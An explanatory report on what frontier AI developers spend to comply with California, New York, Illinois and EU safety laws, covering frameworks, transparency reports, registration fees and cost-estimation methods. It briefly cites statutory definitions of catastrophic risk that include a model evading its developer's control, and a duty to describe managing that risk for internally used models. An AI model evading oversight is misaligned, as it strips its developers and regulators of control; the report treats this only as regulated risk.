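# What frontier AI developers spend on safety paperwork, incident reports and independent audits

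## What developers must write, file and pay for

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws regulating the companies that build them. The three state laws target "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The largest companies must publish a safety framework (a document on how they assess and limit such risks), describe each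 new model, report serious incidents to a public authority and, in Illinois from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year.

This work requires staff time, legal review and fees, but companies disclose almost nothing about the amounts. An estimate can start from the statutes, which determine how many documents are due each year.

### Administrative, substantive and incremental cost

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help a novice with dangerous biology. Running the test is a substantive cost, because the money goes toward making the model safer. Writing up the result for a regulator is an administrative cost. The incremental cost is what the company spends only because of the law.

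In an invented example, the test costs $300,000 and the write-up takes 100 hours at $150 an hour, or $15,000. The company would have spent 80 of those hours anyway on its system card, the document developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The law therefore adds 20 hours, or $3,000. If the company ran the test only because a statute required it, the $300,000 would also be an incremental cost, but still not an administrative one.

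The gap between administrative and incremental cost is probably wide in this industry. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges in its legislative findings that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and its only criticism there is that some of them give inconsistent or insufficient information. The act also accepts a system card in place of a separate report if the card contains the required information.

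But paperwork can create substantive costs later. New York can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, so once a company publishes a promise to run a certain test, the state can enforce it. A careful lawyer will therefore want to review the whole framework before the company publishes it.

### The duties

California acted first, with *SB 53* (2025). New York then amended its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two states.

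The EU AI Act sets general duties, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU code) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. Companies send their filings to the European Commission's AI Office.

In the table, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

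| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Who | Frontier developers; heavier duties for large ones | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
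| Safety framework | Large developers: public, with yearly review | Same; changes public within 30 days | Same as New York, from 2028 | To the AI Office, with yearly review |
| Document for each model | Public transparency report at release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Confidential Model Report to the AI Office, with later updates |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers: every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Large developers: every three months, to the new AI office | Large developers: every three months, to the Emergency Management Agency | No separate filing |
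| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to the new AI office | Within 72 hours, to the Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | To the AI Office; deadline depends on the harm |
| Registration | None | Large developers: every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Large developers: every year, plus a fee | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold |
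| Compliance audit | None | None | Large developers: yearly, from 2028 | None; outside evaluation in some cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report is short. New York requires seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework, and these summaries make up most of the writing.

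The framework is a longer document. New York and Illinois require it to cover the same ten topics, including the capability thresholds that signal danger, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of third-party assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while Illinois requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the frameworks and transparency reports due in California and New York as identical. A framework written to New York's standard should therefore work in all three states, so the other two add more legal checking and filing than new drafting.

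The Illinois act is unclear about when transparency reports become mandatory. It sets a 2028 start date for the framework and the audit but gives no separate date for the reports. McDermott, in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, reads the reporting duty as starting in 2028 too. The act's wording fits a 2027 start at least as well, although the fuller report required of large developers summarizes assessments under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. The date makes little difference to what developers spend, because California and New York will already require nearly the same report, except for the machine-readable format that Illinois adds.

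The state penalties are small compared with the European one. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million. The €15 million figure is the ceiling only for companies with turnover below €500 million. In New York, the main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that misses a transparency report breaks the law but doesn't face the $1 million fine. Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's penalties, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

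### The thresholds and the companies above them

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Legislators use the total number of operations as a rough proxy for a model's capability. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower. It creates a presumption that a provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

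The $500 million test covers gross revenue for the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation counts as large. The computing test can apply before any product exists, because New York's definition includes a company that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

Published estimates count models rather than companies. Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, counted only a handful of models above 10^26 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. For the lower European threshold, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Since one company usually trains several such models, a reasonable working assumption is five to eight large frontier developers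 under the state laws and ten to fifteen companies above the EU threshold. Bot Mutiny notes in *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) that neither New York's law nor the state's announcement names a covered company.

The projections also depend on outside estimates of how much computing each developer uses. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI training, bases its own projections on hardware prices, the length of training runs and how developers divide computing among models. It warned that a fixed threshold would cover a growing number of models unless regulators raised it, but Anthropic's recent disclosure suggests the opposite.

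### Which 2026 models the state laws cover

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation the company used for training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

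Whether the state laws cover those models depends on what counts as training. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then refine it, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. California, New York and Illinois all count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a hypothetical base model needed 7 × 10^25 operations, adding 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold for a frontier model. Adding 4 × 10^25 instead would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold even though neither stage exceeds it alone.

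Anthropic's figure seems to follow the same method. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that it includes the later stages of training. On that basis, most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside all three state laws. The state definitions do not mention some kinds of computing, such as using one model to generate training data for another, so it is arguable whether these count. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act expressly counts the computing used to generate training data.

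A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single frontier model. If Anthropic has trained one, as the word "most" suggests, it must still write a framework, file quarterly summaries and register. Transparency reports, however, are required only for individual frontier models, so the company doesn't have to produce one for a model below the 10^26 threshold, however capable. Incident reports are also required only for frontier models, though Illinois encourages reports about others. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

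A hypothetical large developer releases six models in a year, two above 10^26 operations and four between 10^25 and 10^26. State law requires transparency reports for only the first two, so a budget that treats every release as a frontier model would include four reports too many. All six models exceed the European threshold, which means up to six Model Reports. The state requirements may hardly affect how much the company writes, since developers tend to publish system cards for their main models whatever the law requires. But state law doesn't require the work on four of the six cards, so that work should not be counted in the incremental cost of the state laws.

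A "substantially modified" frontier model needs a new transparency report. Each large developer sets out in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so it has some say over how many reports it must write.

Outsiders cannot yet list the covered models, because labs generally keep their training computation secret. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceed 10^26, that Claude Opus 5.5 probably does too, and that several earlier Opus models fall below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this would bring in more Claude models and affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The proposal would multiply the number of state reports, though mostly for models that already have a system card.

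### Registration and fees in New York

New York charges large frontier developers for the costs of an office that its act created within the Department of Financial Services. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened an online registration portal on November 10, 2026. Large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. From that day, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the office's costs.

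The statement is a modest filing that lists the company's names and addresses, three contact people and its major owners. For a privately held company, the major owners are everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A private company that raises money often may have to refile well before the two years are up.

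The payment is harder to budget for because the New York State Senate text contains no dollar amount. It directs the department to recover its direct and indirect costs of administering the act from large frontier developers "in pro rata shares", but doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or the number of companies. As a hypothetical example, an office of ten people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2.5 million. If five registered developers shared that equally, each would pay $500,000. If the department divided it by revenue, a developer with half of the group's revenue would pay $1.25 million.

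Early bills could be much lower because the office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. But the state's enforcement effort is growing. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act does not make clear whether developers must help pay for that unit. DIGIT can also adopt rules that require further reports, which would add to developers' paperwork and raise its own costs.

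A company that did not register for a full year would face daily fines totaling $365,000 on top of the assessment it owed, and would be operating unlawfully in the state.

Illinois has a similar system with yearly renewal. An earlier version of the bill set each large developer's fee at its proportional share of the agency's estimated costs for the current year, plus any shortfall from previous years. A developer that registers in both states will help pay for two regulators.

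## How the costs are estimated, and how reliable the estimates are

Nearly all estimates of what a reporting rule costs rest on one formula:

incremental cost = (hours per report × hourly rate × reports per year) + outside fees − what the company would have spent anyway

US federal agencies must estimate the cost of responding whenever they ask the public for information. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a review by Congress's audit agency, sets out the official steps. An agency multiplies the number of respondents by the number of responses each gives per year and the hours each response takes. It prices those hours at a wage rate, adds resource costs such as equipment and record storage, and leaves out work that companies normally do as part of business.

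The following example uses assumed figures for the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. If each summary takes 60 hours at $150 an hour and an outside lawyer charges $5,000 to review it, the year's four summaries cost $56,000. If the company would have spent 40 of the 60 hours on each summary anyway, writing the same material for its own safety committee, the incremental cost is $32,000.

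The hours, the hourly rate and the baseline (the share of the work a company would have done without the law) are all guesses, and the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Lowering it from 80% to 60% doubles the share of the cost attributed to the law, from 20% to 40%, and an outsider can rarely tell which baseline is right.

### Hourly rates

California has official wage rates for this kind of work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that economists assessing the cost of new state privacy rules valued a lawyer's time at $100.61 an hour and a compliance officer's at $42.67. Their blended rate of $56.40 is the simple average of the rates for a lawyer, a compliance officer and an office worker, as if each did a third of the work.

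| Work | Hourly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Office support | $25.91 | California's official assessment |
| Compliance officer | $42.67 | California's official assessment |
| Software developer | $91.14 | California's official assessment |
| Lawyer | $100.61 | California's official assessment |
| Cybersecurity consultant | $148 | Crowdsourced contract data, quoted by Rinehart |
| Operations or legal officer, San Francisco | €100 | €200,000 salary over 2,000 hours |
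| Research scientist at a frontier developer | €212 | €424,906 salary over 2,000 hours |
| Outside law firm | $1,000 | Assumed |

The two salaries come from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which took the higher one from an Anthropic job advertisement. California's rates are for ordinary businesses, since the privacy rules could apply to up to 52,326 of them. A frontier developer pays its researchers at least twice California's lawyer rate, and researchers have to supply much of a safety document's content.

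Wages also leave out benefits such as insurance and paid leave. GAO found that benefits were omitted from 84 of the 119 federal estimates in which employees would do the paperwork for an employer. Adding benefits at 33% of wages to one of these, for food assistance forms, would have raised the estimated cost from $356 million to $474 million. Adding the same percentage to California's lawyer rate would bring it to about $134.

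### The Future Society's estimate for one model

The most detailed public estimate for general-purpose models covers a draft article that the EU never enacted. In December 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, the nonprofit The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft. The article would have required providers to test their models with help from independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system (the procedures and records a company uses to keep its work up to a standard).

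The estimate varies with the number of operations used in training:

| Cost per model | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,333 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €981,281 | €1,414,243 |

For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed five extra full-time staff for three months. Three operations and legal officers cost €150,000 in total, and two researchers who attack the model to find its weaknesses cost about €212,500. In this estimate, each tenfold increase in computing lengthens the work by a third, so the largest models need 5.33 months.

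External evaluation has more parts. For a model at 10^24 operations, one month of work costs:

- 10 days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, or about €27,594 at the exchange rate the totals imply
- 1.5 full-time staff at the developer to support them, or €34,371
- a flat €30,000 for the evaluator's other costs

These add up to €91,965. The Future Society then assumed a 10% chance that the model would fail and need a second evaluation, so it multiplied the total by 1.1 to get €101,162. At 10^25 operations, it assumed a 50% chance of a repeat, which gives €137,948. At 10^26, the evaluation lasts three months, so the experts and support staff cost three times as much while the flat fee stays the same. That brings the total to €215,895, or €410,201 with a 90% chance of a repeat.

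The assumed failure rate therefore accounts for €194,000 of the external bill for the largest models, and the memo gives no data to support that rate. The flat fee has some basis in the cost of conformity checks in other industries, which ranges from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products.

The Future Society based its figure for documentation and quality management on the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, which estimated €20,000 to €30,000 for the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system and roughly €330,000 for a quality management system. The Future Society added the upper documentation estimate to the quality management estimate. It argued that general-purpose models are more complex than high-risk systems but that Article 28b was less strict, and that these two differences roughly cancel out.

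#### How much of it is paperwork

Internal evaluation is mostly a substantive cost because it pays for testing, although the team's legal officers presumably spend part of their time on records. Documentation and quality management are mostly administrative costs. External evaluation could be classed as either. It consists of testing a model, but The Future Society describes its purpose as verifying compliance and distinguishes it from the red-teaming that developers already do.

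Administrative costs at 10^26 operations are €360,000, or 25% of the total, if external evaluation is counted as substantive, and €770,000, or 54%, if it is counted as administrative. Writing about the model accounts for no more than €30,000 of the administrative costs, or about 2% of the total.

Counting the full cost of a quality management system for every model probably overstates the total for a company with several models, because a developer sets up the system once and then maintains it. For six models in a year, the flat per-model figure gives €2.16 million. One system at €330,000 plus six sets of documentation at €30,000 each comes to €510,000, excluding maintenance.

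#### What it leaves out

The Future Society priced only the duties it considered new. It left out five duties in Article 28b: data governance, energy reporting, the summary of copyrighted training data, registration in an EU database and keeping documents for ten years. Its memo also has no line for outside lawyers or the computing used in evaluations. The EU code and the state laws have since added work that the memo could not have covered, including safety frameworks, incident reports and updates after a model's release.

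The salaries appear to exclude benefits and stock. Adding 33% to staff costs to cover these would raise the total for a model trained with 10^26 operations from €1.41 million to about €1.69 million.

The memo recommended stricter binding rules than negotiators were then considering, so a low estimate suited its argument. The Future Society tried to avoid underestimating the cost by choosing expensive inputs, such as San Francisco salaries and the highest-paid job it could find. However, the memo also left out some costs, which lowers its estimate.

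Its main result, that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model, depends heavily on what counts as investment. (The upper figure should be 1.36%. The published one seems to be a sum of percentages that were already rounded down.) For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the estimated investment of €457 million includes €413 million for chips and other hardware, which a company can reuse for later models. Compliance would cost about €1.03 million, which is 0.22% of that investment but 2.5% of the estimated €41 million labor cost. The euro amounts are therefore more useful for budgeting than the percentages.

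### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The US government has published one estimate for frontier developers, which covers reporting but not testing. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. BIS estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents (Federal Register, 2024).

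The often quoted 333 hours per company comes from dividing 5,000 hours by 15 companies, but BIS expected "between zero and 15 companies" to exceed the thresholds. If only eight did, the same total would come to 625 hours each, and if only five did, 1,000. BIS also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models, so many of the 15 would have been reporting on computing clusters, which probably takes less explanation than the results of safety tests.

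A company with something to report would first send a notice by email. BIS would reply with questions about its training plans, its security measures, the results of red-team tests and who held the model weights. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. BIS did not divide the 5,000 hours among these steps or convert the total into dollars. At California's lawyer rate, 333 hours cost about $33,500 and 1,000 hours about $100,600.

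Industry groups said the figure was too low. CCIA wrote in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that BIS "vastly underestimates" the time involved. SIIA, the software industry's association, said the same in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), based on its members' experience. Neither group gave its own estimate. Both asked for reports to be due once or twice a year, and a higher estimate supported that request.

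The most useful objection came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the teams that would have to contribute: those that run computing infrastructure, build models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, plus the lawyers who support each team. An agency can easily miss this coordination if it imagines one person filling in a form. The Chamber had surveyed its members, but it did not publish an estimate of the hours either.

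Peko Wan, co-chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, estimated in PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses* that staff would cost $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Spread over 333 hours, that is $1,700 to $2,450 an hour, which is implausible for employees. At an assumed $150 an hour, it would cover 3,800 to 5,400 hours, or two to three people working full time. A company might hire a permanent team of that size for the task, but the estimate deserves little weight because the article shows no calculation and Wan's company does not develop frontier models.

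Nobody tested these numbers against real filings, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule. It was still a proposal in November 2024, when AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, copied it in the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The think tank LawAI had expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records that President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on January 20, 2025.

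### Why official estimates err in both directions

The industry groups may have been right that BIS's estimate was too low, but official estimates can also be too high. GAO examined 200 of the largest federal information requests, 50 from each of four agencies, and found large mistakes in both directions. In one published figure, the Department of Agriculture understated the cost of keeping food-labeling records by $270 million. The Department of Health and Human Services overstated the burden of a health insurance request by about 12.8 million hours, which officials blamed on two arithmetic errors.

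Small assumptions about time caused other errors. The Food and Drug Administration assumed that a pharmacist needs five seconds to hand a patient a medication guide. A distributor pointed out that some pharmacists would have to print the guide first, and the agency changed its figure to three minutes, 36 times as long. The Department of Transportation left a 30-second task out of its estimate for vehicle inspections, which understated the total by about 450,000 hours a year.

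Agencies often have no data on how long a task takes. Of the four agencies GAO studied, only the Internal Revenue Service reported surveying the people who do the paperwork. The others used existing records when they could and otherwise relied on professional judgment. In 76 of the 200 cases, the agency did not convert hours into dollars, although the White House budget office requires it and had approved all 76.

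Agencies underestimate costs when they forget a task, omit employee benefits or overlook the time that teams spend coordinating, and overestimate them when they count work that companies already do. Both errors are likely for frontier developers, because their documents need input from many highly paid people and largely existed before the laws did.

BIS could have estimated the costs more reliably than most agencies, because it had at most 15 companies to ask. It had already sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024, but its proposal cites no data on how long the survey took to complete.

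### Language models' estimates for the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act also has an hours estimate, but language models produced it. Will Rinehart, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, asked leading models to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, June 2025) reports answers ranging from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

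The price depends on who does the work:

| Assumption about the first year | 1,070 hours | 2,810 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All at California's blended rate ($56.40) | $60,000 | $158,000 |
| All at California's lawyer rate ($100.61) | $108,000 | $283,000 |
| Three-quarters at the lawyer rate, a quarter at an assumed $1,000 for outside counsel | $348,000 | $915,000 |
| All at an assumed $1,000 for outside counsel | $1.07 million | $2.81 million |

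No company would send all of this work to a law firm, so the bottom row is an upper limit. The choice of rate still changes the result much more than the differences among the models' estimates do. At the lawyer rate, later years would cost between $28,000 and $161,000.

Rinehart opposed the bill and presented its burden as heavy, while The Future Society supported strict rules and called their cost negligible. Yet if Rinehart's hours are priced at California's lawyer rate, the first-year cost is lower than The Future Society's estimate for a single model. The two estimates cover different work, since most of The Future Society's total is for evaluations and quality management, and Rinehart's hours are mainly for legal and administrative work.

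#### How far to trust the method

Asking a language model for an estimate is cheap, and the answer includes a list of tasks that a person can check. Rinehart had tried this three months earlier on the BIS proposal, telling each model to act as a company's compliance officer. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded from this and two tests on California's privacy rules that official figures were probably too low. The BIS results support that conclusion only weakly, since ChatGPT's estimate was below the official 333 hours and Grok's was close to it. The models may also have had access to the official figure, which was already public.

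Rinehart described the estimates as "heroic" and offered them as a gut check. He pointed to research in which models simulated more than 1,000 real people after reading long interviews with them, and he hoped a similar approach could work for paperwork. His own test used neither interviews with compliance staff nor timesheets. Newer models would probably divide the work into tasks more carefully, but they would still lack any record of how long the work takes at frontier developers.

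A publicly shared Claude conversation titled *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* appears to be one of the outputs behind the RAISE Act range. It lists eight groups of tasks, including 400 to 600 hours to write a safety protocol and 100 to 150 to prepare for incident reports. It gives totals of 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 for later years, but the items add up to only 1,900 to 2,600 and 800 to 1,115. The top of Rinehart's range for later years is the same 1,600 hours, so it may be almost 500 hours too high.

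The list also does not account for work developers had already done. For a developer that already had a safety framework, most of the 400 to 600 hours for writing one would not add to its costs.

New York then changed the law. The version the models read required an annual outside audit, and the shared output included 300 to 400 hours of the developer's own time for it in the first year. The enacted act doesn't require an audit, and removing that item from the corrected sum leaves 1,600 to 2,200 hours. But the act now requires quarterly summaries, a transparency report for each new frontier model and registration with the state, none of which are on the list. These changes may roughly cancel out, but nobody has redone the estimate.

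### The €400,000 and 17% figures

Two figures that critics of the EU AI Act often cite, a compliance cost of €400,000 and a 17% increase in the cost of an AI system, are for "high-risk" applications. This legal category includes software for screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

The 17% comes from a 2021 study that the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, led for the European Commission. The study took an average AI system costing €170,000 and added up the cost of five requirements: training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The total was €29,277, or 17.2%. The think tank later clarified that this applies only to a company that was doing none of the required work beforehand, so it is a maximum.

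The €400,000 figure comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, which said in 2021 that a small business would pay up to that much to deploy a high-risk system. Nearly all of it seems to be for quality management. The Commission's study estimated that a new quality management system would cost up to about €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, a total of €401,400. A company that already had one would pay much less.

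The Commission's €330,000 is also the largest part of The Future Society's flat €360,000, so an error in the Commission's figure would affect both estimates.

Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that compliance for a high-risk system would cost about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterward, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. These amounts suggest what a company might spend to build a compliance program from nothing, but a large frontier developer would not be starting from nothing.

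### Estimates for the laws now on the books

No government, company or researcher appears to have published an estimate of what developers will spend under California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 or the EU code. The code says only that assessing and mitigating systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", as DeepLearning.AI's article notes.

Some older estimates can still serve as rough checks on a budget. BIS's 333 to 1,000 hours a year covered quarterly reports on training, security and test results. The state laws require less in their quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, so a budget for those summaries alone should probably be lower. The Commission's €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation is the closest published figure for writing up one model. At The Future Society's two salary rates, it would pay for between about 95 and 300 hours of work. It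 was meant for narrower systems than frontier models, so a developer should treat it as a minimum for a full Model Report and subtract whatever its system card already covers.

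## Writing safety frameworks, model documentation and transparency reports

A large frontier developer reviews its one safety framework every year but writes new documents for every model it releases. At Anthropic, the model documents take far more work. The company published at least 12 system cards between January and October 2026, one of which is 319 pages long.

### The safety framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has released a free template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that combines the EU code with California's SB 53. A key marks the source of each passage. The template can save a company some drafting, but it leaves gaps for technical decisions the company has to make itself, such as when to test a model during training and why. METR warns that the text may not fully comply with the laws and is not state of the art, which the EU code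 requires.

The state laws leave the division of labor to the company. The hours below are assumed, for a large developer adapting an existing framework to the state laws:

| Step | Staff | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the text | Policy and compliance staff | 100 hours | 30 hours |
| Supply thresholds, test plans and security measures | Safety researchers and security engineers | 120 hours | 40 hours |
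| Check each promise against the law and actual practice | In-house lawyers | 80 hours | 30 hours |
| Approve | Executives and a board committee | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Publish and archive | Communications staff | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Total | | 330 hours | 115 hours |

At $150 an hour, the work costs $49,500 in the first year and $17,250 in each later year. Twenty hours of outside counsel at $1,000 an hour would add $20,000.

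Technical input takes the most time because much of the content can only come from specialists. For example, SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The lawyers then have to ask each team whether it keeps the commitments in the draft.

The EU code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company to complete its internal approvals within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. In the code's suggested structure, a board committee oversees risk and an executive who does not run research or product development monitors it. A company without such an executive might have to hire one, which could easily cost more than writing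 the framework.

The yearly review can be short under the state laws, which require updates only "as appropriate". The EU version takes more work because the company has to judge whether its framework will still be adequate over the next 12 months, list and explain every failure to follow it, and plan a remedy for any failure that might happen again. Compliance staff would need to collect records from every team involved, and lawyers would want to read the result closely because it records the company's own failures.

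Changing a framework between reviews adds work. In all three states, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires a changelog for every update, and developers must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. If a material change takes 40 hours to justify, approve and publish, it costs $6,000 at the same assumed rate.

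### The documents for each model

#### The transparency report

The basic report takes little time to write. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) has a summary table for each model with its release date, the kinds of input and output it handles, and links to its usage policy and system card. A policy employee could probably fill in this table in an hour or two. Large developers must also add summaries of catastrophic risk, which take longer to write and can go in the system card.

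The transparency report is due by the time the company deploys the model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate or help develop it does not count. A company therefore does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps internal, but it must still submit the quarterly risk summaries.

#### The system card

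Anthropic's 12 system cards cover:

- Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview
- Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one card
- Sonnet 5 and Opus 5
- Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also share one card
- Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5

The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. A later review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, puts the next version's card at more than 200 pages. Anthropic published a separate Risk Report in August 2026.

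Much of this documentation goes well beyond what state law requires. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5.5 covers the model's political even-handedness, how often it makes up facts and how well it performs ordinary tasks, none of which is a catastrophic risk under the state definitions. The teams that run the tests have to supply and explain the results, so a long card needs work from many researchers and an editor to combine it.

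Cards for less capable models can rely on earlier work. Anthropic based part of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 on the finding that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risks the company had already assessed. For Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated tests of biological and chemical capabilities and skipped the tests with human experts. Twelve cards therefore cost less than twelve times as much as the card for a new flagship model.

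Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have disclosed how many hours their system cards take or how many people work on them. If a 200-page card took three hours a page, including revisions but not testing, it would take 600 hours and cost $90,000 at $150 an hour. Twelve such cards would take 7,200 hours, or a year's work for 3.6 full-time employees, and cost $1.08 million. The three hours a page is a guess, and the totals rise or fall in proportion to it. OpenAI and Google may not publish as many pages of system cards as Anthropic, so the same budget may not apply to them.

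#### The EU documentation form and training-data summary

The EU code includes a standard form for describing a model, which *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) calls user-friendly. The form applies to providers of general-purpose models whether or not their models pose systemic risk, with some exceptions for open-source models. Engineers who built the model would supply most of the answers. Signatories also promise to keep the documentation up to date (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*).

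The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the content used for training. Staff who manage the training data would have to write it, and copyright lawyers would want to check it. Anthropic's hub describes the training data for Sonnet 5.5 in one short paragraph that names broad categories, such as public web information and data generated by other models. A fuller summary raises a different legal problem from a safety report because copyright owners can use it to look for their own work.

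#### The Model Report

The Model Report is the most demanding of the per-model documents. The developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also provide:

- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with the methods and scoring
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
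- the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything)
- its safety and security measures, including the attackers it expects to withstand
- its plans for developing the model over the next six months

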